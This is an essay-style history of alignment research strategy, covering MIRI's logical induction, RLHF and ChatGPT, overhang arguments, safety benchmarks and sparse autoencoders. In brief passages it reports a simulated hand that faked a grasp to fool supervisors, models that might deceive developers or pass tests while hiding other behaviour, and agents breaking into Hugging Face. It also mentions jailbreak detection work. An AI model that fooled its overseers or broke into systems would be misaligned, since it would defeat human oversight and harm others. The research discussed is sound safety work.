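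Most of their colleagues gave the danger from AI as the reason. Garrabrant and Demski share that concern, but they decline to say which disaster solving each puzzle would prevent. They do not imagine a future system doing harm because it is "too Bayesian", meaning that it follows the standard rules of probability too closely, and they do not expect anyone to write an AI in second-order logic. They argue more generally that today's basic concepts of agency are probably the wrong ones, because they break down when the agent is part of the world, and that developers who still have only these concepts when they build powerful systems will be in a bad position. They also argue that, since evolution produced brains without the help of better concepts, developers are unlikely to find such concepts just by trying to make AI more capable.

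A more specific story might mislead by suggesting that current ideas are nearly right and need only small repairs. But if researchers refuse to give one and say only that solving a puzzle will help people understand agency better, colleagues can't check whether the work would prevent a particular failure or whether that failure is likely.

Garrabrant and Demski also recommend intellectual curiosity as a way of working, though they say it is not the ultimate reason for their choice of topic. They argue that curiosity draws people towards the places where their understanding fails. Someone who thinks only about practical impact, they argue, is tempted to rely on shaky premises to reach something solid early.

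The researcher from the earlier sections could meet this temptation when she applies for a grant. To explain how her work on similar networks will make AI safer, she may have to assume that future systems will be neural networks, that the similarity will hold in them, and that inspectors will have access. She needs all three assumptions to make her case, which gives her a motive not to examine them. If she is merely puzzled by the similarity, she loses nothing by finding out that it disappears in larger networks, and she may even find that more interesting. This is an advantage of curiosity, but it applies only to the premises within her project. Garrabrant and Demski's choice of topic rests on the premise that safety requires better concepts of agency, and a person who enjoys the puzzles has a motive not to examine that premise.

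Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also did research at MIRI, has defended curiosity on psychological grounds. In *Please don't throw your mind away*, he describes newcomers who are so alarmed by AI that they give up their earlier interests. One of them had been wondering why an octopus in a video was swirling its arms, but stopped thinking about animal behaviour to study machine learning. Benson-Tilsen does not object to studying machine learning, but he thinks urgency often produces imitation thinking, such as rehearsing arguments from blog posts, and that even real thinking done under urgency tends to crowd out play.

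Benson-Tilsen argues that play connects ideas more thoroughly and trains people to find their own questions, which matters most in a field that has not yet settled what its questions are. He says it also leads people away from what everyone else is doing. Kitcher's model partly supports that last claim, provided that playful researchers don't all become fascinated by the same puzzle. Benson-Tilsen's boldest claim is that a person's sense of fun reflects information about what is worth thinking about that the person isn't aware of. If Medawar was right about how easily interest grows with study, that sense is a much weaker guide to what is worth thinking about. Benson-Tilsen offers no data to settle this. He would also dislike people using his essay as a productivity method, since he warns that people who play in order to reduce the danger from AI are no longer really playing.

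Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board when Soares wrote his 2018 update, takes up the same worry in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022). People had told her they had put parts of their ordinary lives on hold because AI was an emergency. Her first principle is that the time-scale of the emergency matters. Someone whose house is on fire is right to drop everything for an hour. On the AI Futures group's short timelines, the emergency would last for years, and a researcher who gave up sleep, friends and idle thought for that long would probably do worse research by the end. Even a strong belief in short timelines is therefore a poor argument for giving up curiosity altogether. Neither essay estimates how many hours a week to leave for it.

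### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known mathematical result concerns uncertainty about facts that are already logically determined, such as a digit of π that nobody has computed. A sensible person gives that digit a 10% chance of being a 7. Ordinary probability theory rules this out, because a reasoner must assign probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what she already accepts, and 0 to everything that contradicts it. The digit follows from the definition of π, so her probability should already be 0 or 1. The theory describes a reasoner with unlimited time to think, which no real person or machine has.

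In 2016 Garrabrant and four colleagues, including Soares and Benson-Tilsen, proposed a standard for reasoners with limited time. They imagined a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which she will buy or sell a share. She sets new prices every day while a separate program slowly proves theorems. Traders look for mistakes in her prices. Each trader is a computer program that must choose its trades reasonably fast, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far.

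A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible winnings grow without limit. Losses and winnings are possible if they would occur in some outcome that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind can exploit her prices.

Suppose she keeps pricing statements of the form "this distant digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents. If the digits behave as though they were random, which seems true but is unproven, one statement in ten is true. A trader can sell her a share, wait until somebody computes the digit, and then sell her another. It gains 20 cents nine times out of ten and loses 80 cents the tenth time, so its average gain per share is 0.9 × $0.20 − 0.1 × $0.80 = $0.10. Suppose it starts with $1 and risks a tenth of its money on each bet. A win multiplies its money by 1.025 and a loss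 multiplies it by 0.9, so its money doubles about every 59 bets, and it can never lose more than its first dollar. She is therefore not a logical inductor. To become one, she must let the price settle towards 10 cents, where this trader can no longer make money.

The paper also gave an algorithm that meets the standard. It keeps adding traders, limits how much each can lose, and searches every day for prices at which their combined trades could gain almost nothing, whatever turned out to be true. Such prices always exist because each trader must adjust its orders smoothly as prices change.

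If a reasoner meets the standard, her probabilities also eventually become consistent with one another. If a simple rule generates an endless series of provable statements, she learns to trust each new one as it appears, even when its proof would take far longer to find. But these guarantees apply only in the long run. The standard allows her probabilities to be nonsense at first, for any finite time, and gives no way to know when that will end. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical problems.

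Before publishing, MIRI took what Salamon considered paranoid care to make sure that logical induction was not dangerous. Two years later, Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers were not using it and were not supposed to. It was the kind of progress he wanted because it provided a theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, when nobody could write down any such theory a few years earlier. He called it at least a clue to why people say "probably" about mathematics, and thought it might bear on AI systems that reason about mathematics in the same way. Demski and others have since extended the approach from beliefs to decisions. So far it has influenced only other theory, and nobody has shown that it made an AI system safer.

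### What outsiders could judge

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of AI safety research, reviewed MIRI's work in 2016. It had strong reservations about the research but gave MIRI $500,000. In 2017 it promised $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine-learning researcher from outside MIRI had reviewed logical induction very favourably.

The foundation's staff also tried to write down in detail why agent foundations would reduce the danger from AI. They put in more than 100 hours, including conversations with MIRI and technical advisers, and drafted several arguments. The drafts didn't capture MIRI's views well, and the staff member who reported on the effort did not find them persuasive. He fell back on a simpler case that some basic science seemed worthwhile, because nobody had a satisfying explanation of how an AI system should reason and make decisions,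 and it is important to know what one is doing when building such a system. This case supports basic science in general but gives no special reason to prefer MIRI's kind. As he understood MIRI's position, other kinds might also work, but MIRI knew of none that looked as valuable.

MIRI's leaders held a much stronger view, that a catastrophe was very likely unless somebody made significant progress on many of these particular problems. After talking with them, he often still had no clear account of why they believed this.

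Some of the difficulty may come from the nature of deconfusion. Soares pointed out that a clarified idea usually sounds obvious once somebody has stated it, so a reader who never shared the confusion sees little to admire. He apologised that his own academic papers did a poor job of explaining what he had been confused about, and said that readers of MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had done the research. This is a plausible explanation of how good work could look unimpressive from outside, but a group that was getting nowhere could offer the same explanation, and a funder has to tell the two apart. Logical induction was easier to judge because outsiders could check its theorems and confirm that the mathematics was right and deep, though whether it brought anyone nearer to safe AI was still a matter of opinion.

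MIRI tried to track its own pace. Its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) records that Garrabrant was taking over from Soares in forecasting each year's progress in every research area. Such forecasts can expose wishful thinking about speed if someone can say what would count as progress.

### The change of strategy

In his 2018 update, Soares wrote that none of his colleagues expected the new software-based research to end soon, and that some hoped it would eventually lead to a way of working on all the basic alignment problems. By the end of 2020, MIRI was reporting limited progress in these directions, and its research leaders had begun to look for more promising ones. Soares and Yudkowsky came to feel that their past research had failed. They knew of no new direction they wanted to work on themselves, though they still thought trying to solve alignment was the most useful thing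 the world could do. In 2022 Soares published criticism of other people's plans, which he thought mostly avoided the central difficulty.

MIRI (2024) wrote in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Harlan (2024) wrote in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* that the institute's new top priority was public communication and policy change. A member of MIRI's communications team wrote that it still did some alignment research, though much less than before.

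One early contributor to agent foundations, whose ideas led to a well-known result on how computer programs can cooperate, now sees little connection between the field and the AI systems that companies are building. He has kept working on it because he finds it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. His account is some evidence against Benson-Tilsen's view that fun is a good guide to what is worth thinking about. It may also suggest that MIRI chose the wrong policy, but it is one person's judgement, and MIRI was betting partly on systems that do not yet exist.

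MIRI itself puts more weight on the shortage of time. Its 2024 verdict covered the whole field, including the researchers who had chosen practical targets, so it does not single out theory as the mistake. But the progress MIRI reported in 2020 was slower than it had expected, and its expectations already took the need for hurry into account, since Soares had written in 2018 that haste was essential. Lack of time cannot explain all of that disappointment, unless the problems were much larger than MIRI had thought.

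A theorist whom MIRI used to support blames how it carried out the work. She considers the broad goals of agent foundations necessary for any serious approach to alignment, and credits MIRI with important progress on them. She also thinks it became something of an echo chamber, paid too little attention to earlier research out of hubris, looked for problems when it should have looked for tools, and was badly organised. She adds that when MIRI all but declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of this kind was doomed. Her own research is theoretical, so she has a stake in the matter. But her complaint about the echo chamber fits MIRI's decision to stop publishing most of its results when it most needed people to find its mistakes. Soares had already named the loss of outside feedback as a drawback of doing so.

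Kitcher's model supports a few long-shot bets on independent approaches, which suggests judging the original decision more leniently. MIRI had three researchers in 2015, and its work did not assume that advanced AI would resemble the neural networks of the day. It did not solve alignment, but a sponsor should have expected such a bet to fail most of the time.

The field should still learn something when a bet like this fails. Other theorists have built on logical induction, and newer groups continue to work on related questions. They can learn much less from the research that MIRI began in 2017 because most of it was never published. They cannot tell whether the ideas were wrong or a small team ran out of time to develop them.

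## Human feedback training: safety research that also made better products

While MIRI studied problems with no visible connection to existing AI systems, Paul Christiano argued that alignment researchers should work on the kind of system engineers were already building. Christiano had written papers on agent foundations before he joined OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. There he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. He meant it as groundwork for safety, but it also made AI products much easier to use. People in the field still disagree about whether it did more good than harm.

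### The prosaic argument

Christiano called an advanced AI system "prosaic" if people could build it without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. In practice, this meant neural networks like those of the mid-2010s, trained with much more data and computing power. If powerful AI would arrive that way, researchers could already work on aligning it by experimenting on smaller systems of the same kind.

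Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, describes the origins of this argument in *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of alignment research at the leading AI companies. Christiano was answering two groups. Some people thought nobody could do meaningful work before learning more about what powerful AI would look like. Others, especially at MIRI, thought prosaic systems were probably impossible to align, so people would have to understand intelligence much better before building anything powerful.

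Ngo thinks Christiano's forecast of how AI would develop has proved correct. But he thinks Christiano overlooked the possibility that engineers might build a system without understanding intelligence and still need that understanding to align it. This is why Ngo now works on agent foundations. If he is right, Christiano could have predicted the systems correctly but misjudged which research they need.

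The prosaic argument is about which systems to study, so it is compatible with choosing questions either out of curiosity or to reach a goal. The researcher who wonders why neural networks resemble each other is studying prosaic systems out of curiosity. Christiano's programme targeted a goal now known as scalable oversight, which is to enable people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. People can train a system by judging its outputs only while they can tell good outputs from bad ones. Someone who cannot follow a long computer program, for example, may approve it without noticing a fault.

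Around 2018, researchers were discussing three proposals for getting past this limit. In Christiano's iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of several AI assistants, a new assistant learns to imitate the whole team, and the person then works with copies of the new assistant. In debate, proposed by Geoffrey Irving, two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. In Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling, assistants that people have already trained help them judge the next one. Yudkowsky objected that amplification hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the assistants, and Ngo broadly agrees.

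All three proposals need a reliable way to train a system on human judgements, and RLHF was meant to provide one. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* quotes Christiano's later description of it as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder problems such as debate. His theory of change therefore had at least one more step, in which researchers would use RLHF to develop something better.

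### How RLHF works

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. Most people can recognise a backflip, but it is hard to write a formula that scores one. The robot began by moving at random. A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict these choices. The robot's controller then learned by trial and error to earn high scores from the reward model, and the person compared clips of its new attempts. After about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, the robot could do backflips.

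The reward model gives each clip a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into a prediction:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the reward model predicts that the person will choose A 73% of the time. If she chooses B, training adjusts the model to raise B's score relative to A's. People only have to say which of two clips is better, not rate each clip on a scale.

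The same project produced a small example of the supervision problem. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Because the person giving feedback rewarded what looked like a grasp, the hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it. The team solved the problem in that scene by adding thick white lines to help people judge depth, but supervisors of a more capable system may not notice that they are being fooled.

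OpenAI then applied the method to language models. GPT-3, its large model of 2020, had learned only to continue text, so it might respond to a question by writing more questions. To make InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, paid labellers first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. The labellers then ranked several of the model's own answers to each request, a reward model learned from the rankings, and the language model practised giving answers that scored well. During practice, the program used a score of roughly this form:

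score = r − β × ln(p/p₀)

Here p is the probability the model now gives its answer, p₀ is the probability it gave that answer before this training began, and β is a number OpenAI chose. If an answer has become ten times as likely and β is 0.5, the program subtracts about 1.15 from the answer's reward. This penalty makes the model less likely to move far from its earlier behaviour to get high scores.

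The penalty is useful because a reward model only approximates what people want. In a 2020 project on summarising text, OpenAI researchers varied how much they trained models against a reward model. With too much training, the predicted scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less. Yudkowsky, a critic of most alignment research, was pleased that the team had foreseen this problem and measured it. When a commenter under *What just happened?* pointed out Yudkowsky's approval, Ngo said it moved him somewhat towards seeing this line of work as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

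Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Training on human feedback was therefore a cheap way for a company to make a model far more useful. The result also showed alignment researchers that human judgements could steer a language model, at least on tasks that people could judge.

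### What RLHF contributed to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Ngo, it combined techniques from InstructGPT with much of the code of WebGPT, a system that used a web browser to answer questions. Several alignment researchers had worked on WebGPT, partly because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. A member of OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team recalls telling them at the time that this was obviously not a good theory of impact. ChatGPT was enormously successful and drew many billions of dollars into AI.

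In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano stood by his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020, but rejected the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. He also thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only by supervised learning on good conversations. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed, and Ngo finds Habryka's objections convincing. Critics replied under Christiano's post that OpenAI had probably tried supervised training and that it worked less well. Another view was that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker.

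Ngo cites the InstructGPT comparison as evidence against Christiano because he thinks the larger model had supervised fine-tuning. But the headline comparison was with plain GPT-3, which had never trained on the labellers' answers, so the result reflects the benefits of both supervised training and RLHF. In separate comparisons, labellers preferred the supervised models to plain GPT-3 and the RLHF models to the supervised ones. This supports Ngo's view that RLHF added something, though it cannot show how many people would have used a version of ChatGPT trained without it.

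Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, also objected to the comparison because OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to produce answers that labellers preferred, and then used labellers to judge it. OpenAI had partly checked for this by asking labellers who had supplied no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But these labellers were doing the same job for the same company, so their preferences may still differ from the public's. Ngo has since accepted that allowing for this effect could greatly reduce the apparent hundredfold advantage.

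The critics also tried to estimate how much investment ChatGPT led to. One participant thought $10 billion was plausible, and the same discussion includes a guess of $200 billion to $500 billion for total AI investment in 2023. On those figures, ChatGPT accounted for 2% to 5% of that year's investment, and RLHF for some part of that. These guesses date from early 2023 and leave out any effect ChatGPT's success had on investment in later years.

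Even if ChatGPT needed RLHF, it might have arrived almost as soon without Christiano's work. A defender of the work argued that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway, since Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. If no one had developed RLHF, the defender thought, cruder methods would most likely have worked just as well.

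Ngo answers that many of the people who might have done it instead were also working in the name of safety. At DeepMind, Irving led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper presented a general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment, but Anthropic had to build the assistant before it could study how to make it helpful, honest and harmless. If three teams each continue because they expect the other two to, each may be right that stopping alone would change little, even though all three could have delayed the result by stopping together.

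Christiano's theory of change also depended on what came after RLHF. Ngo thinks the next step more or less never came. He knows of only two attempts at more principled scalable oversight research at OpenAI, and neither got very far. At Anthropic, AI systems took over more and more of the judging of other AI systems, which Ngo thinks makes it harder to tell whether a model is deceiving its developers. The defender of RLHF also thought the strongest argument against its value was that most follow-up work had not worked well with GPT-3. If researchers had to wait for stronger models anyway, they gained less from having RLHF early.

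Sam Marks, who leads scalable oversight at Anthropic, still thinks Christiano was right to start with RLHF. If a team trains a model through debate and it does well, the team needs a simpler method for comparison to tell whether the debate helped or the model merely benefited from the human judgements. This is a good reason to study RLHF before debate, but a weaker reason to develop RLHF into a product, because a laboratory comparison does not need millions of users.

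### The overhang argument

Some researchers went further and argued that speeding up AI could itself make the world safer. They worried about an "overhang", a stock of unused means of progress such as computer chips, money or easy ideas. If nobody uses these for years, AI may improve very suddenly once somebody does, so these researchers would rather use them up early, while systems are still weak. Christiano made a similar argument for RLHF. He thought that without it, people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be faster and more abrupt when they discovered their mistake.

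A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose AI capability starts at 0 points. Better hardware adds one point a year, and steady research adds another. At 10 points, systems are strong enough for researchers to learn from them what dangerous AI will be like, and at 12 they are dangerous.

| Course of events | Score reaches 10 | Score reaches 12 | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
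| Steady research from the start | 5 years | 6 years | 12 months |
| No research for 4 years, then 3 points a year | 5 years 6 months | 6 years | 6 months |
| No research for 4 years, then 2 points a year | 6 years | 6 years 8 months | 8 months |
| Steady research, with hardware growth doubled after year 4 | 4 years 8 months | 5 years 4 months | 8 months |

If research catches up at three points a year, the delay does not postpone the danger, and it halves the time people have to study systems that are close to dangerous. At two points a year, the danger comes eight months later, but people still have four months less to study those systems than they would with steady research. Someone who prefers steady research must think those four months are worth more than the extra year the delay gives before the score reaches 10.

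One commenter under Ngo's post thinks time is worth much more when AI is near the dangerous level, because alignment research and politics will be easier when people have such systems in front of them. Ngo had objected that things take time, so earlier work allows more work later. The commenter agrees that this brings powerful AI sooner, but replies that the overhang argument is about how fast AI improves once it reaches a given level, regardless of when that happens.

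The last line of the table is a more serious difficulty. If an impressive product attracts investment in chips, hardware also grows faster, and the field loses time both before and during the critical period. A delayed field would also attract investment, but later. The same defender of the argument accepts that this faster hardware growth can undermine it. Ngo notes that AI investment made up 39% of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025. Another commenter, who used to find the argument extremely convincing, now thinks recent events are reasonable evidence against it. He doubts that progress would have been much faster if the boom in language models had come four years later.

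Ngo also thinks the argument is too easy to adapt. People have used it to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public understanding, each time assuming that something else would limit AI later. If safety researchers find reasons to speed up every input, none will be left to limit AI. Many safety researchers now take seriously the possibility that AI systems will rapidly improve their own software without more chips, so a chip shortage would not prevent a sudden jump. The defender replies that such a jump would still be slower if it happened earlier, when the world had fewer chips.

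### Expected consequences or understanding

Ngo also criticises the general practice of choosing research by its expected consequences. Many futures are possible, and almost any project helps in some of them. A researcher who wants to do a project for other reasons can rationalise it by concentrating on those futures, and sincerely conclude that it will reduce the danger. Large salaries, prestigious jobs and the wish to have an impact make this more tempting.

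Ngo earlier tried to keep the distinction between alignment and capabilities research by favouring studies of worst-case behaviour and of how models reason internally, but he has now given up "alignment research" as a rallying cry. Classifying research by motive would not help much, since someone who trains the world's most capable model to study its safety would count as an alignment researcher. Ngo proposes instead that research is reliably valuable if people of high integrity do it and aim at deep scientific understanding. He also suggests that researchers choose as if they were deciding for many others who face the same choice, and that they state publicly which beliefs their decision depends on.

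To apply the last suggestion, the researcher could write down, before building her test for coding assistants, that she expects companies to use it to find false claims they would otherwise miss. If they used it only for advertising, she would have to admit she had been wrong or explain why she was continuing. A written prediction lets colleagues notice when her reasons change, though it does not prevent rationalisation.

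Deep understanding is a less clear standard. An explanation of how networks learn may help engineers as much as inspectors, and Ngo approves of some work that he admits is useful for capabilities. His standard also relies on a prediction that understanding will do more good than harm. That prediction may still be safer than Christiano's, since it does not depend on one particular next step. But a researcher fascinated by neural networks could use the standard to rationalise her fascination, just as an ambitious one could use the overhang argument to rationalise taking a job.

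Marks disagrees with Ngo about what makes good science. He thinks researchers will do worse science if they avoid questions that look like capabilities questions, or if they ask them in secret. He also doubts that people can recognise deep progress by argument alone, and thinks practical applications help separate real insights from illusory ones. Ngo replies that he does not want to forbid any questions. He objects that asking only whether a method such as debate works reveals very little, while someone who studied it with open curiosity might find many interesting things. He compares this curiosity to Darwin's fascination with birds and beetles that other people found mundane.

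Curiosity and a practical goal can work together. In the summarisation project, a team with a practical aim asked when its method would fail and found a pattern of general interest. A team that cared only about the product might have stopped once it found the best setting. Marks's point about applications is strongest when the application resembles the eventual goal. Improving today's chatbots is a real test of a method, but it may be weak evidence that the method will work on systems that people cannot supervise.

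Marks accepts that he is following much the same policy as Christiano and Leike, and says he should change course if that policy made things worse, but he is not convinced that it did. Today's AI systems cause far less havoc than they could. Many write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor, and they are somewhat useful for tasks with no simple score, including safety research. Marks thinks this is probably largely because people chose to build AI from language models, which he considers safer than the alternatives. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of this to luck.

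The commenter who defended the overhang argument also thinks the alignment community has done considerably more good than harm. He says anyone who wants to discredit its reasoning has to weigh the two, because its members never claimed that faster progress was harmless. Ngo says he cannot show that the harm was greater, because nobody can reliably judge what would have happened otherwise. If so, his critics cannot be confident of the benefits either. Ngo instead criticizes the community's arguments, which he thinks are lopsided and changed too slowly after events such as ChatGPT. Bad arguments are a reason to distrust the community's next prediction, but they do not show that its work did harm.

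Another commenter thought the danger of rationalisation might instead be a reason to prefer standard methods of weighing costs and benefits, because other people can check each step. A judgement that a piece of work is "deep" is harder to check, as Open Philanthropy found when it tried to assess MIRI.

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, says that in early 2023 the group discussed ways to make language models better at acting on their own, such as giving them space to work through problems, as people do on paper. Its members saw that these ideas would advance capabilities, so they did not write them up and worked instead on theories of agents composed of other agents. Kulveit says they got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping people and raising money, though their funding improved in 2026. He thinks most people cannot keep making such sacrifices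 without gradually persuading themselves that the more rewarding work is harmless. Ngo hopes that a small community that gives credit for restraint could grow. Neither Kulveit nor Ngo can say how much withholding the ideas delayed anything, since other people developed similar ones.

### Problems that companies will solve anyway

Wei Dai, a long-time contributor to alignment discussions, offers a way to choose topics that depends less on estimating such effects. He distinguishes "legible" safety problems, which company leaders and governments can easily see and understand, from "illegible" ones, which they cannot. A chatbot that insults customers is a legible problem, while a system that behaves well in every test but would behave differently with more power is much less legible, at least until something goes wrong.

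A company has its own reasons to fix a legible problem, and may be unable to sell its product until it does. Dai concludes that an outsider who solves the problem early mostly helps the company release the product sooner. But the company might release a system without solving its illegible problems, so an outsider who works on those can achieve something the company would not have. Outsiders can also help by making those problems legible.

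A commenter who presented the argument under Ngo's post added a point about timing. Accidents will eventually make some problems obvious, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The field will then have about the same amount of time to respond whether or not safety researchers helped companies reach that point sooner. If they didn't help, the field will also have had more years to think about the problems that nobody could see.

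Another commenter thinks this confuses two degrees of legibility. A problem may be obvious enough for a company to spend money on it, but not obvious enough for the world to stop AI development until somebody solves it. The company might then release a product with a partial solution, which outside work could still improve. The commenter accepts the weaker conclusion that extra work on visible problems achieves less than people expect, because those problems attract effort anyway, and that making hidden risks visible is very valuable.

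Dai's argument weakens the case for the researcher's test for coding assistants. Customers are annoyed when an assistant claims to have done work it hasn't, so companies will probably try to fix the problem without her. Her best reply would be that companies notice only the false claims that customers catch, and that her test finds the others. Her puzzle about similar networks is neglected, but that alone doesn't make it the better choice, because a neglected question may not involve a hidden safety problem. Dai's argument supports looking for dangers that companies overlook, which is still targeted research.

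### Which safety benchmarks track general capability

Ren and colleagues (2024) tested one part of this dispute in *Safetywashing*. They asked whether models that do better on safety benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) are simply the more capable ones. If so, a company could report safety progress that it would have made anyway by building more capable models. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

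They took many language models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined them into one general capability score per model, weighting the tests to capture as much as possible of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no overall relationship, and −1 means opposite rankings. If five models come in the same order on both, except that the top two are swapped, the correlation is 0.9.

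One of the researchers reported under Ngo's post that about half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with general capability. These included benchmarks of how well a model satisfies human preferences, which is what RLHF trains for. But more capable models did worse on a benchmark that counts knowledge useful for making weapons as unsafe. When Ren and colleagues tested how well models estimate the chance that their answers are right, one common score rose with capability, but another score for the same ability did not.

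The correlation describes the benchmark, so it cannot show whether a particular piece of research made models more capable. Even a high correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is unimportant. If stronger models make fewer dangerous mistakes, they are safer in that respect, though safety researchers may not need to work on it. A benchmark that measured only chance would have a low correlation, so a low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is valuable. A relationship that holds among the models of 2024 also may not hold for much stronger systems, especially if they learn to recognise tests.

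Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone proposing a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, instead of relying on a verbal argument that the benchmark matters. A reader commenting on Ngo's post asked for results on the models of 2025 and 2026, but nobody in the thread provided any. The researcher could still use the method on her own project by running her test on coding assistants of different strengths and checking whether the stronger ones already make fewer false claims. If they make just as many, companies are not solving the problem just by building better models, and she has a reason to continue.

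## Interpretability: from understanding networks to testing for usefulness

Engineers can use human feedback to change what a model does without learning how the network works. Interpretability is the study of how the processes inside a neural network produce its outputs. Safety researchers want it because a model could pass every test of its behaviour for the wrong reasons, and someone who could read its internal workings might notice. The field began with researchers examining networks to see what was there. In 2025, one of its leading teams decided that this approach was making too little progress and started choosing projects by practical tests, while other researchers kept to the original aim.

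### Networks as a subject for natural science

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published studies of a network that recognised images. They examined it much as early biologists examined cells under a microscope. Each neuron outputs a number, its activation, for each part of an image. Some neurons had high activations for curves at a particular angle, and others for windows or wheels. The group also traced how the network combined these features. One neuron detected cars by combining evidence of windows near the top of a region and wheels near the bottom.

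Olah's group called a set of connected parts like this a circuit, and hoped to explain a whole network one circuit at a time. This reverse-engineering programme became mechanistic interpretability. Researchers could study a part such as a curve detector without having a use for it. The group also conjectured that different networks learn much the same parts, which is the similarity that puzzles the researcher in the earlier examples.

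Many neurons could not be interpreted individually. One, for example, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) made superposition the first problem to solve because the rest of the programme depended on solving it.

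A layer with two neurons can represent three concepts by giving them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the second concept is present, the neurons output −0.5 and 0.87. We can test for a concept by multiplying each output by the matching number in the concept's direction and adding the results. The second concept scores 1 and the other two score −0.5, so a rule that ignores negative scores gives the right answer. If all three concepts are present, the outputs cancel to zero, as if none were. The scheme works as long as few concepts are present at once, but the first neuron takes part in representing all three, so nobody can tell what it is for by looking at it alone.

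### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that tries to undo superposition. It takes the activations at one layer of a language model, usually a few thousand numbers, and turns them into a much longer list of numbers called latents, nearly all of them zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from the few latents that are not zero. In one common version, the steps are:

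f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (number of latents above zero)

Here x is the list of activations, f the list of latents and x̂ the rebuilt activations. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make the loss small, and the researcher chooses λ, the penalty for using a latent. If λ is 0.1, rebuilding with an error of 4 from 20 latents gives a loss of 6, while an error of 3 from 40 latents gives a loss of 7, so training pushes toward the less accurate version with fewer latents.

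Researchers hoped that each latent would stand for one concept, because listing the few concepts in a text should be the shortest way to describe it. To check, they collect the passages that activate a latent most strongly and look for what they have in common. Many latents do have a recognizable common theme, but the loss rewards only accurate rebuilding with few latents. The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) notes that not every latent corresponds to something a person can interpret and use.

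By 2024, SAEs had become the main hope for reverse-engineering networks. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of that year on them, and found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of latents. The team later admitted that, although a perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, it had not known what a slightly smaller error would allow anyone to do.

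### The comparison with simple probes

In March 2025 the team published a test of whether SAEs were useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had no list of a model's true concepts to compare the latents with. They reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with hard problems, such as detecting a deceptive model, they should already do something that methods needing fewer resources could not.

The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless requests looked harmful because they quoted a dangerous question, but they asked only how many words it contained. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training. A detector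 that relied on incidental features of the training examples would do badly on this test.

The simpler method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and classifies a request as harmful if the total is high. The SAE detectors did the same with 1 to 50 latents instead of all the activations. Smith and colleagues expected the SAE detectors to work better on unfamiliar requests, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn coincidental patterns in the training data.

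The opposite happened. Given one harmful and one harmless request chosen at random, the linear probe scored the harmful one higher almost every time on familiar kinds of request and 99.9% of the time on unfamiliar ones. A single SAE latent could not fit the training examples. About 20 latents fitted them and worked on similar requests, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. When the team trained linear probes on activations reconstructed by the SAE, performance fell by about 0.001 on the training examples and 0.048 on unfamiliar requests, so the reconstruction had lost information that mattered mostly for unfamiliar requests.

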